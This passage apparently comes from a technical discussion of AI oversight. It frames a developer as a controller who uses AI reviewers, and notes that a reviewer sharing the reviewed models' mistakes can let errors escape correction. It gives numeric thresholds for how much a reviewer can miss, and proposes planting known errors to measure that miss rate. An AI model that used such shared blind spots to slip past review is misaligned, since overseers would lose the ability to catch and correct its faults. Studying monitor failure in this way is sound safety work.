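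A developer acting as a controller can use AI help to shorten the delay between a fault and its correction, but an AI reviewer may share the mistakes of the models it reviews. In the group whose shared error grows at 0.485, a correction of strength 0.5 stops working if the reviewer misses just over 3% of the error. A correction of strength 1 still works if the reviewer misses half, provided it acts quickly enough. A developer can estimate the missed share by planting known errors in the agents' work and counting how many the reviewer reports.
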